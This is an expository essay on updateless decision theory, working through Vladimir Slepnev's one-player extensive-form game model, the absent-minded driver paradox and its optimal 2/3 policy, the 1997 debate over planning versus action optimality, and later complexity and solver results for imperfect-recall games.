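# Updateless decision theory as a one-player game: Vladimir Slepnev's model and the absent-minded driver

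## What are the absent-minded driver problem and updateless decision theory?

The absent-minded driver is a puzzle in game theory about a person who faces the same choice twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), a paper on how the usual tools of game theory apply when a player forgets. Wei Dai separately proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. According to UDT, an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior beliefs (those it held before observing anything), whatever it has observed since. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that sets the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can tell apart. In February 2014 Vladimir Slepnev proposed on LessWrong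 that a large part of UDT amounts to picking the best policy in a game with a single, possibly forgetful, player, and the absent-minded driver is his simplest case.

### The driver's story

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the highway and get off at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. These payoffs are utilities, so he would be indifferent between the motel for certain and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of getting home and a 3/4 chance of ending up in the disastrous area.

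At an intersection he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this about himself while he is still in the bar. (Anyone who finds it hard to believe that a driver could lose count at two can follow Piccione and Rubinstein and picture the seventeenth intersection.)

The driver has only two plans that don't involve randomness. If he plans to exit, he exits at the first intersection and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he continues at both intersections and ends up at the motel, which gets him 1 and is the better of the two. To get home, he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but he can't carry out that plan because he can't tell the intersections apart. Leaving himself a note would help, but Piccione and Rubinstein exclude external memory aids from the problem.

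### Game trees and forgetting

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a game tree, or extensive-form game. The driver's tree starts at the first intersection. Exiting there ends the game with payoff 0, and continuing leads to the second intersection, where exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1. Each intersection is a decision point, where the player picks a branch. Other trees also have chance moves, where something like a coin toss picks the branch with fixed probabilities. The driver's tree has none, so any randomness in his trip has to come from his own choices.

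The tree represents what the player knows by grouping decision points into information sets. When choosing, the player knows which set it is in but cannot tell the points in that set apart. Every point in a set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to work out where it is, and a strategy must treat all the points alike. The driver's two intersections form one information set. He may still have beliefs about which intersection he is at, and game theorists disagree about whether those beliefs should make him abandon the plan he made in the bar.

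Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. Piccione and Rubinstein define it using the player's record at each decision point, which lists in order the information sets the player has been in and the actions taken there, ending with the present set. A game has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same record. The absent-minded driver would know where he was if he still had his record, which is (intersection) at the first intersection and (intersection, continue, intersection) at the second. These two points share an information set but have different records, so the game has imperfect recall.

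Most cases of imperfect recall are less strange than the driver's. Suppose someone hides a key in the left or the right drawer at night and by morning has forgotten which. The two possible mornings belong to one information set, and their records differ in the move made the night before. A player can also forget an observation rather than an action, such as how a coin landed. But the owner of the key always knows that it is morning and that he has already hidden the key, so, unlike the driver, he never reaches the same information set twice in one run of the game.

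If the driver continues at the first intersection, he enters the same information set a second time, and by then he has forgotten that he ever made a choice. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. Game theory after Kuhn had mostly excluded imperfect recall of any kind, and some later authors who allowed it still excluded absentmindedness.

The driver could have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth, so the problem doesn't require a bad memory. John Isbell gave another reading in 1957, in which the "player" is an organization whose many agents share the same interests and act at different moments. They all follow one set of instructions, either because the instructions have to be simple or because the agents cannot communicate. This reading matters later because several UDT problems involve many people or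 many copies of one person.

### Pure, mixed and behavioral strategies

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set. The driver has two pure strategies, "exit" and "continue". There are two different ways to add randomness.

A player using a mixed strategy chooses a complete pure strategy at random, once, before play. The driver could toss a coin in the bar, then exit everywhere on heads and continue everywhere on tails. He would get 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, and never get home. No mixed strategy can do better than his best pure strategy, because its expected payoff is an average over pure strategies. The same holds in any one-player game.

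A behavioral strategy sets the probability of each action at an information set, and the player draws independently at every visit. Suppose the driver now tosses the coin at each intersection. Half the time he exits at the first and gets 0. A quarter of the time he continues once, then exits and gets home for 4. In the remaining quarter he continues twice and gets 1 at the motel. Piccione and Rubinstein give the expected payoff as 1.25, which is already better than always going to the motel.

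In the forgotten key example, by contrast, randomizing once works better than randomizing at each decision. A player who tosses a coin once to choose between "hide left, look left" and "hide right, look right" finds the key every time, while a player who tosses separately for hiding and looking finds it half the time. With perfect recall, a player can achieve the same results with either kind of randomizing.

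The driver gains from randomness because the same odds apply twice in one run. Let $p$ be the probability that he continues at an intersection. Getting home takes one "continue" and one "exit", so its probability is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for both pure strategies and positive for everything in between. Without absentmindedness, a run reaches each information set at most once, so the expected payoff changes along a straight line as the odds of one action at that set vary and everything else stays fixed. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the player can move the odds to the better end, one set at a time, and arrive at a pure strategy that does at least as well.

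Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with the result that a behavioral strategy can be strictly better than every pure one only if there is absentmindedness. For any tree with absentmindedness, randomizing during play is strictly better under some payoffs but not others.

### Updateless decision theory

In the usual approach to decisions under uncertainty, an agent starts with a prior, observes something, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the updated beliefs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai dropped the explicit updating step.

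Dai's agent is a computer program S. Its input X is a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is its decision. The world is a larger program that runs S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. The agent may not know which world-program it belongs to, so it starts with a probability for each candidate. When it receives X, it evaluates how all these programs would run if S returned each possible Y. It scores the results using the original probabilities and returns the best Y. Working out the consequences of an output can be very hard, and Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" module.

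Such an agent still takes account of what it sees. A world in which S never receives X, and which does not depend on S's answer to X in some other way, contributes the same amount to the total for every Y. That world therefore does not affect the comparison, and the agent does not have to set its probability to zero. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. Under the best policy, the agent states 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, just as it would with Bayesian updating.

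A reader raised the same worry about Slepnev's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), objecting that a blackjack player has no reason to think about the cards he drew in other universes. Slepnev replied that the player's choices with other cards do not follow from his choice with these, so the terms for those universes are constant and UDT recommends ordinary blackjack. This seems right. UDT can differ from the usual recipe when a single choice takes effect in more than one place. On the highway, S receives the input "at an intersection" up to twice in one run, and its answer applies both times.

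### UDT 1 and UDT 1.1

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1, chooses an act for the present observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it as a formula. On input $X$, the agent returns the output $Y$ that maximizes

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E).$$

Here $E$ runs over the possible histories of all the world-programs together, $U(E)$ is the utility of that history, and $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that $E$ happens if the agent answers $X$ with $Y$. The formula does not use a posterior probability.

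Dai had assumed that an agent choosing each act this way would end up with the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample. A powerful being copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 considers what its choice implies about copy 2's. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options look equally good, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons identically and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

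The repair, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole map from observations to acts. The agent sets its input aside and compares complete input-output maps $f$, so that McAllister's formula becomes

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

The agent finds the best map first, then looks up the entry for what it has observed. The copying problem has four maps, and the two that win are "1 takes A, 2 takes B" and the reverse. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, and each gets $10.

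A UDT 1 agent could also win here if its mathematical intuition already linked 1 with A and 2 with B, but UDT 1 doesn't guarantee this link. *UDT1.01* (2024), a later restatement on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the agent in different situations to a team whose members all want the same thing. The team can get stuck at an outcome that no member can improve alone, even though a joint change would help everyone. UDT 1.1 allows the joint change. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, now defines UDT this way, as following the mapping from observations to actions that is best according to the agent's prior.

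The two versions are equivalent for the driver. He has one information set, so his map has one entry, and choosing that entry is the same as choosing the whole map. If he may randomize instead of choosing a definite act, the entry is his probability of continuing.

### Slepnev's part in the discussion

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, was among those working on the mathematics of UDT on LessWrong in these years. His 2010 explanation already borrowed the term "information set" from game theory and gave each possible universe a weight that the agent never revises. He called the idea very fruitful but told a reader that he was still undecided about accepting it.

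AlephNeil, then a newcomer to LessWrong, put UDT on a game tree before Slepnev did. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) leaves out the programs and source code and draws the problems as trees for one player, who may forget earlier steps and so return to the same information state within a single run. UDT then means choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated before conditioning on any observation. AlephNeil listed the absent-minded driver among the problems this solves.

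In February 2014, Slepnev posted a compact model of the idea built from standard game theory, in which the solution is the behavioral strategy with the highest expected utility. He was responding to another simplification of UDT that had just appeared on the forum, and he presented the two as equivalent. He claimed no novelty for the game theory, which was decades old. He was interested in sorting the problems people had been using to test UDT into those that fit such a tree and those that need something more.

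## How does Slepnev's model work?

Slepnev's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014) defines the model in six short clauses:

1. The game is a tree. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, and each leaf has a utility.
2. Every other node is either a chance node or a decision node.
3. Information sets group the decision nodes that the player can't tell apart.
4. The player may have imperfect recall, in which case the present information set doesn't reveal which sets came before it.
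5. The player can use behavioral strategies rather than mixed ones.
6. The solution is the behavioral strategy with the highest expected utility.

A commenter called badger helped Slepnev correct his terminology. Slepnev had initially confused imperfect information, where a player can't see an earlier move, with incomplete information, where one player knows more than another about the payoffs.

Clause 4 is a little narrower than Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of imperfect recall. Someone who forgets which drawer holds the key still knows which information sets he has been through (the night's, then the morning's) and has forgotten only what he did. This is imperfect recall under their definition but doesn't fall under clause 4. The difference doesn't matter here, because clause 6 applies to any tree, whatever the player forgets.

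### Is the model equivalent to Simple UDT?

Slepnev was responding to Benja Fallenstein's *SUDT*, a post on what Fallenstein called Simple Updateless Decision Theory. Fallenstein wanted to write down UDT's answers to simple problems without the formal logic of Slepnev's earlier models. An SUDT problem has a set of possible worlds $\omega$ with prior probabilities $P(\omega)$, and a set of situations in which the agent may have to act. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each situation. An outcome function $o(\omega,\pi)$ gives the result of following $\pi$ in world $\omega$, and $u$ is the utility of that result. The agent picks the policy that maximizes

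$$\sum_{\omega}P(\omega)\,u(o(\omega,\pi)).$$

Slepnev kept the fixed prior and the choice of a whole policy, and added an order of moves. In a comment under Fallenstein's post, he had worried that SUDT assumes all coin flips happen before all actions, when somebody might flip a coin because of something the agent did. He asked whether a one-player game tree would be a good model of SUDT, discussed it with Fallenstein, and then wrote his own post, in which he calls the two proposals equivalent.

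The claim mostly holds up. An SUDT problem can be turned into a tree in which chance picks the world at the root, and the player then chooses an action for every situation in turn, without knowing the world or remembering its earlier choices. These choices make up a policy, and the leaf gets the utility of the outcome. To convert a tree into an SUDT problem, all its coins are tossed in advance, including coins that play may never reach. Each possible list of results is a world, and a world plus a deterministic policy leads to exactly one leaf. This also handles coins that depend on the agent's actions.

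The absent-minded driver is an exception to this equivalence. An SUDT policy assigns a definite action to each situation. The driver has only one situation, so he has two policies, and the better one is to continue, for a payoff of 1. Slepnev's model gives him 4/3. The models agree if we let the driver's "action" be a probability $p$ and include in each world an independent random number between 0 and 1 for each intersection. The driver then continues wherever the number is below $p$. Without this small change, the equivalence covers only deterministic policies.

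Both models also take the agent's values as an input. One commenter objected that an agent might care only about the world it actually lives in, which can change the best policy. Fallenstein replied that values are part of the problem definition and that a decision theory isn't meant to constrain them, but conceded that in some problems an agent with such values chooses exactly as if it had updated.

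### Solving the driver's problem

Suppose the driver continues with probability $p$ at each intersection. He ends up in the disastrous area with probability $1-p$, at home with probability $p(1-p)$, and at the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

$$V(p)=0\cdot(1-p)+4p(1-p)+1\cdot p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope of this curve is $4-6p$, which is zero at $p=2/3$. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is the maximum, and $V(2/3)=4/3$. Piccione and Rubinstein give the same solution, stated as a 1/3 probability of exiting.

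| Probability of continuing | Disastrous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always exit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 (fair coin) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 (best policy) | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 (always continue) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy gets the driver home slightly less often than the fair coin does. It makes up for this by sending him to the disastrous area less often and to the motel more often.

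The payoff also equals $V(p)=\tfrac{4}{3}-3\left(p-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$, so it falls with the square of the distance between $p$ and 2/3. Using a fair coin gives the driver only 1/12 less than the maximum, and any $p$ strictly between 1/3 and 1 gives him more than always continuing.

This calculation doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. $V(p)$ adds up the payoffs for all the ways the trip can end, each weighted by its probability as seen from the bar. The information set matters only because it forces the driver to use the same $p$ at both intersections. Slepnev considered it a bonus that his model neither specifies nor uses probabilities for the nodes within an information set. He knew that game theorists disagree about the driver, but he found it strange that anyone doubts that the best strategy is the best, and he didn't discuss the disagreement further.

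### Why does the kind of randomness matter?

Clause 5 matters for the driver because a single random draw in the bar would get him no more than 1. By Isbell's result, which Piccione and Rubinstein prove as their Proposition 1, a behavioral strategy can beat every pure one only in a tree with absentmindedness. In other trees, shifting all the probability to the better action, one information set at a time, leads to a pure strategy that does at least as well. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) still uses this as a shortcut, assuming that there is no absentmindedness so that a pure strategy can always achieve the best payoff.

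Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that for every tree with absentmindedness, one can choose payoffs that make randomness help. In any such tree, some path passes through one information set twice and takes a different action each time. They put a payoff of 1 at the end of that path and 0 everywhere else. No pure strategy can reach the payoff of 1, but a behavioral strategy that gives every action some probability sometimes will.

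Slepnev's post didn't originally contain clause 5. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in the comments that Slepnev had assumed, without saying so, independent randomization at each node, whereas a strategy in game theory more commonly means a single random draw over complete plans. Garrabrant thought the right interpretation for a given real-world problem was an empirical question, and gave an example. Someone makes two identical copies of you and puts them in identical situations. Each must choose A or B, and you win only if the choices differ. You always lose if the copies are deterministic, because they choose the same thing, but you win half the time if each can randomize independently.

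Garrabrant's copies have nothing to tell them apart, so in Slepnev's model they form one information set that play passes through twice. If each copy chooses A with probability $q$, they win with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/2. Dai's copies, in the problem that led to UDT 1.1, could do better because each saw a different number.

Slepnev edited the post to state the assumption. Garrabrant still objected that behavioral strategies seemed to need a nondeterministic agent. Slepnev answered that it seems reasonable to let the driver flip a coin whenever he faces a choice. Garrabrant accepted this, noting that two nodes in one information set only have to look the same to the agent, so a coin can land differently at each.

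But Garrabrant raised another case, in which a predictor called Omega simulates a deterministic program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the program won't pick. The program can't win the dollar without an outside source of randomness. Garrabrant therefore wanted to distinguish a deterministic UDT agent from a randomized one, which is the same agent with a coin it can flip any number of times.

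Slepnev agreed that there was a difference and said he didn't know which kind of agent describes humans better. He left the post unchanged because randomness hardly mattered in the other toy problems and readers could remove it from the model. Garrabrant called this a good solution and suggested labeling information sets to show where the player can randomize, with randomization allowed by default.

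Slepnev's default seems right for a forgetful player. To carry out a plan drawn at random in the bar, the driver has to remember at each intersection which plan he drew. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) leave mixed strategies out of *Imperfect-Recall Games* because, they argue, such strategies would imply a form of memory. But Garrabrant is right that a coin is a piece of equipment, and whoever builds the game tree has to decide whether the agent has one.

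### How easy is it to program?

Slepnev remarked that the model would be easy to implement as a computer program that could solve some UDT problems automatically. This is true for small trees. The program goes through the leaves, multiplies each payoff by the probabilities along its path, and adds up the results. This gives a polynomial in the player's probabilities, such as $4p-3p^2$ for the driver, which the program then has to maximize. Without absentmindedness, it can do this by trying every pure strategy. Ten information sets with two actions each give 1,024 strategies, but forty sets give more than a trillion.

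This growth is probably unavoidable in general. When the player has perfect recall, known algorithms find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected payoff, so a fast method for this would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even for trees only three moves deep with a single information set, and for trees without absentmindedness.

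One of their proofs turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x or not-y or z", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. In the game, chance picks one condition at random and the player gives a truth value to each of its three variables in turn. The payoff is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. All the nodes for x belong to one information set, whichever condition chance picked, so a pure strategy must give x the same value in every condition. The player can get an expected payoff of 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

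Absentmindedness makes the exact problem harder still, as far as anyone knows. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, show that every polynomial is the payoff function of some one-player game. Chance picks a term of the polynomial, and a term like $x^2y$ becomes a branch where the player must make the "x" choice twice and the "y" choice once to collect the payoff. Solving these games exactly is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The best probabilities can also be irrational, and then a program can only approximate them as decimals. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that the general problem stays NP-hard even when the answer is allowed a fixed error of just under 1/8 of the payoff range.

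These are worst-case results, so they don't show how well programs do on more ordinary trees. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on 61 problems, with trees ranging from 86 nodes to about 23 million. Some problems were random, and others modeled an AI agent that can't tell a test from real deployment, or a search in which the agent must forget the people it has ruled out.

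Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on 27.9% of the problems. Most problems had a four-hour time limit, and Gurobi failed on testing problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. On one search problem with about a thousand nodes, it took 84 seconds, while the methods that improve a policy step by step all took less than half a second.

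Those step-by-step methods scale much better, but they can stop at a policy that is only locally best. Ordinary gradient descent, which keeps moving the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, converged on 72.1% of the problems. A version of regret matching, a technique from poker programs that favors actions that would have done better so far, converged on 90.2% and often found better policies. In the main comparison, all of these methods also found the best policy on the small problems where Gurobi finished. On one random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while gradient descent typically reached 0.55 and regret matching 0.65. The paper also gives examples where both kinds of method end up with arbitrarily bad policies.

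Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use a different approach, which also proves that the answer is optimal. They look for an upper bound on the payoff and write the gap between the bound and the payoff in terms of squares. Squares can't be negative, so no policy can exceed the bound. In the driver's problem, for example, the gap $\tfrac{4}{3}-V(p)$ equals $3\left(p-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$.

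They tried the method on random payoff polynomials with three actions at each information set. It took about 0.02 seconds with two information sets and polynomials of degree 4, about 45 minutes with nine sets, and about 28 minutes with two sets and degree 16. Gradient methods starting from random policies reached the proven optimum 71% to 88% of the time on average, depending on the size of the game, but only about 1% on some games.

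## Is the best plan still the best choice at the intersection?

The disagreement Slepnev set aside arises when the driver reconsiders his plan on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein give two calculations in which he seems to gain by dropping the plan he made in the bar.

### How does the driver talk himself out of his plan?

If the driver can't randomize, his best plan is to continue, which pays 1. This plan takes him through both intersections, so when he reaches one, he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting would pay 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an average of 2. He therefore wants to exit, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he can't have got past the first intersection, so he must be there now and should continue.

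Randomizing doesn't remove the problem. Let $a$ be his probability of being at the first intersection, and suppose he will continue with the same probability $p$ now and at any later intersection. His expected payoff is then

$$a(4p-3p^2)+(1-a)(4-3p).$$

The first bracket is the planning formula, and the second is his expected payoff if he is already at the second intersection. The best $p$ is $(7a-3)/(6a)$, or zero if that is negative. This equals the planned 2/3 only if he is certain that he is at the first intersection. But a driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, which makes $a=3/5$. The best $p$ is then 1/3, and its expected payoff seems to be 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the plan.

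If he switches to 1/3, the belief consistent with his behavior changes to 3/4, and the best $p$ becomes 1/2. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is $p=4/9$, so this is the only time-consistent policy in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense. Its expected payoff at the bar is $32/27$, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he planned for and less than he would get by tossing a fair coin.

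This kind of conflict can also arise without absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a player who sees a chance move, acts, and then forgets the chance move before acting again. Once the player has seen the chance move, a different pair of actions can look better than the planned pair. They compare this to an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but could still send the order to fire. The game tree doesn't specify whether such an order can get through.

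### Does the driver control only one intersection?

*Games and Economic Behavior* published their paper in 1997 with a set of responses. In one of these, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency. A driver at one intersection decides only what to do there. He knows that he would reason the same way at the other intersection, but changing his mind here doesn't change what he does there. He should therefore hold his behavior at the other intersection fixed and ask whether his present action is the best reply to it. A policy that passes this test is called action-optimal.

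The driver has no reason to change the planned policy at the intersection, because exiting and continuing have the same expected value. With $a=3/5$ and the probability of continuing at the other visit fixed at 2/3, exiting has an expected value of $\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4=\tfrac{8}{5}$. Continuing from the first intersection leads home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2, and continuing from the second is worth 1. Continuing therefore has an expected value of $\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 2+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1=\tfrac{8}{5}$.

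No other policy passes. If he continues with probability $c$ at the other visit, and his belief fits that behavior, continuing now beats exiting now by

$$\frac{4-6c}{1+c}.$$

This is positive below $c=2/3$, where he would rather continue for certain, and negative above it, where he would rather exit for certain.

One weakness of this answer is that at $c=2/3$ every action has an expected payoff of 8/5, so the test gives the driver no positive reason to use the odds he planned. Schwarz (2008) adds in *The Absentminded Driver* that the test doesn't rank the alternatives. If the driver has coins with various biases but none with the ideal one, he can use the planning formula to find the next best one.

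Itzhak Gilboa went further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), arguing that no information set should contain two points on the same path. He replaced the driver with two agents who share the same payoffs. Chance determines which acts first, and each takes the other's behavior as given. If both must use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is the driver's planned policy.

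In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein replied to the responses. They found it hard to believe that any driver would see himself as two independent agents. Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get home when the agent who continues acts first, which happens half the time. The expected payoff is therefore 2, which is more than any policy can achieve in the original problem.

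Piccione and Rubinstein replied to Aumann, Hart and Perry, who had dismissed control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". They argued that controlling only the present action is a plausible assumption but not the only one. They asked what mysterious process would convince a driver that changing his action now is a one-off and no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later.

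Other contributors recovered 2/3 in other ways. Joseph Halpern, for instance, let the driver reconsider only the first time he reaches the information set. This sets $a=1$, and the formula above gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that adding specific assumptions makes the paradox disappear, and pointed out that the contributors had added different ones.

They proposed another test, in which a program calculates the driver's odds at each intersection, then offers to replace itself with one that continues with some other probability $p^*$ from then on. It seems a rational driver should always decline. But if the program recommends 2/3, and the driver believes he declined any earlier offer, the usual expected-payoff calculation tells him to accept for some values of $p^*$. The only recommendation for which it never tells him to accept is 4/9.

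They themselves call commitment to the planned policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They find some intuitive appeal both in holding the driver's choice at the other visit fixed and in expecting it to change with his present choice, but they consider neither assumption universally valid. So the dispute was about what justifies the same conduct when he thinks again on the road, not about what he should do if he can bind himself in the bar.

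### Is every best plan action-optimal?

The agreement between the two stages doesn't depend on the driver's particular payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein prove in Proposition 3 that every planning-optimal policy in any one-player tree is action-optimal, provided the player's beliefs match how often each point comes up. They credit conversations with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with this part.

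The proof works by making a small change to the policy. Suppose that at some information set, taking action $a'$ instead of $a$ on a single visit would raise the expected payoff. A new policy moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from $a$ to $a'$ at every visit. The chance that this alters exactly one visit is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that it alters two or more is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes, so the new policy is better and the original can't have been the best plan.

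The same connection holds for the driver. In the fraction $(4-6c)/(1+c)$, the numerator is the slope of the planning curve $4p-3p^2$ at $p=c$, and the denominator is the expected number of intersections he reaches. In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues state the corresponding relation for every tree.

Jessica Taylor proved a version of this result for UDT in 2016. Her agent has no memory, so it acts only on its present observation. Its beliefs weight each situation by the expected number of times the agent will be in it. Under any policy that UDT selects, each action the agent might take is then best according to causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects while holding other behavior fixed. Some policies meet this condition without being optimal.

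Wei Dai's variant of the driver's problem shows how badly the converse can fail. Exiting at the first intersection gives a payoff of 1, exiting at the second gives 0, and continuing past both gives 2, so the best plan is to continue at both. Suppose instead that the driver's policy is always to exit, which makes him certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the next one and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. "Always exit" therefore passes the test, because the test considers changing his choice at only one intersection and he would have to change it at both to get 2.

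Even the worst policy can seem optimal to a driver at an intersection. In this variant, the planning formula gives an expected payoff of $1-p+2p^2$, which reaches its minimum of 7/8 at $p=1/4$. A driver with this policy believes he is at the first intersection with probability 4/5. Exiting and continuing then both have an expected payoff of 4/5, so he sees nothing to gain from changing his policy.

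Passing the test is still useful in computation. Because the best policy can be hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues aimed the step-by-step methods in their 2026 benchmarks at action-optimal policies instead. This is one reason those methods can settle on a poor policy.

The theorem also needs randomization, because a deterministic policy can't change by a small amount. In the original problem without coins, a driver who always continues would gain by exiting once (2 instead of 1), and a driver who always exits would gain by continuing once (4 instead of 0). So no deterministic policy is action-optimal, even though "continue" is clearly the best deterministic plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't consider this case particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein thought it showed the paradox in its strongest form, since a rational choice is always made from a given set of options, which may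 not include tossing a coin. They seem right, because a theory of choice on the road should also cover a driver without a coin.

Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, found another limit to the theorem, which can fail if information sets overlap. Slepnev's model doesn't allow this. The sets overlap, for example, if a driver would recognize the first intersection but can't tell at the second which one he is at.

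### What should the driver believe about where he is?

So far, the driver's beliefs have followed long-run frequencies. If he made the trip many times with $p=1/2$, two-thirds of his intersection visits would be to the first one, so he assigns a probability of 2/3 to being there. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry show that such beliefs can shift without new information. A passenger rides in a car that exits at each intersection with probability 1/2. At the start, the passenger's probability of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4. At an intersection, it is 1/3, even though the passenger was always certain to reach one.

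The passenger can safely bet on this, even though it looks irrational. Suppose a ticket costs \$30 and pays \$100 if the car reaches the end. At the start, the ticket loses \$5 on average. At an intersection, it seems to gain \$3.33. A passenger who buys at every intersection comes out ahead by \$5 per trip on average, because every trip that reaches the end includes two purchases.

Piccione and Rubinstein also considered splitting the probability of each trip equally among its visits to intersections. With $p=1/2$, half the trips end at the first exit, so their only visit gets probability 1/2. The other half have two visits, which get 1/4 each. The driver then believes he is at the first intersection with probability 3/4. People often call the frequency rule "thirding" and the splitting rule "halving", after the answers they give in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a related puzzle about memory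 loss.

Splitting gives the planning formula again if the driver also treats his choice as made at every visit, including past ones. The shares given to a trip's visits add up to the trip's original probability, so each possible trip contributes its payoff times that probability. The sum is again $4p-3p^2$, and the best $p$ is 2/3. Schwarz used this to argue that there is no paradox for halvers. Tewolde and colleagues describe the approach as combining halving with evidential decision theory, in which choosing an action is evidence that one acts the same way in identical situations. Thirding goes with causal decision theory. With either pairing, every policy that is optimal at the planning stage is still a best choice when the agent acts.

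The answer depends on the combination of both assumptions, as the table below shows for the original driver. Each entry is the $p$ that he would not want to revise, followed in brackets by its value as judged from the bar.

| What the driver takes his choice to settle | Beliefs by frequency | Beliefs by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| This visit only | 2/3 (1.33) | about 0.74 (1.32) |
| This visit and any later one | 4/9 (1.19) | 1/2 (1.25) |
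| Every visit, including past ones | about 0.53 (1.28) | 2/3 (1.33) |

Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which beliefs are right, but they found that splitting can lose a player money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a player visits an information set once or twice. At every visit, someone offers a bet that wins \$1.10 if this is the one-visit run and loses \$1 otherwise. A player who splits gives the one-visit run a probability of 1/2 and accepts every time. This player has an even chance of winning \$1.10 or losing \$2 over two visits, an average loss of 45 cents. A player who goes by frequency gives the one-visit run a probability of 1/3 and refuses.

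This loss depends on judging each bet as a separate choice. A halver who treats acceptance as happening at every visit sees that accepting means either winning \$1.10 or losing \$2, and refuses. So the example counts against combining splitting with one-visit choices, a combination that the table already shows missing the best plan.

### The case for 0.53

Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing on the road. They divide the trip into two time periods and consider its three possible endings, which gives six possibilities for where he is in time and how the trip turns out. Seeing an intersection eliminates one of them, namely that it is the second period and he has already taken the first exit. If the two periods start out equally likely, updating on this gives an expected payoff of

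$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p},$$

which is highest at $p=\sqrt{7/3}-1$, or about 0.53. They accept 2/3 for a driver who must fix his odds before leaving and can't change them, but hold that a driver who chooses on the road should use 0.53.

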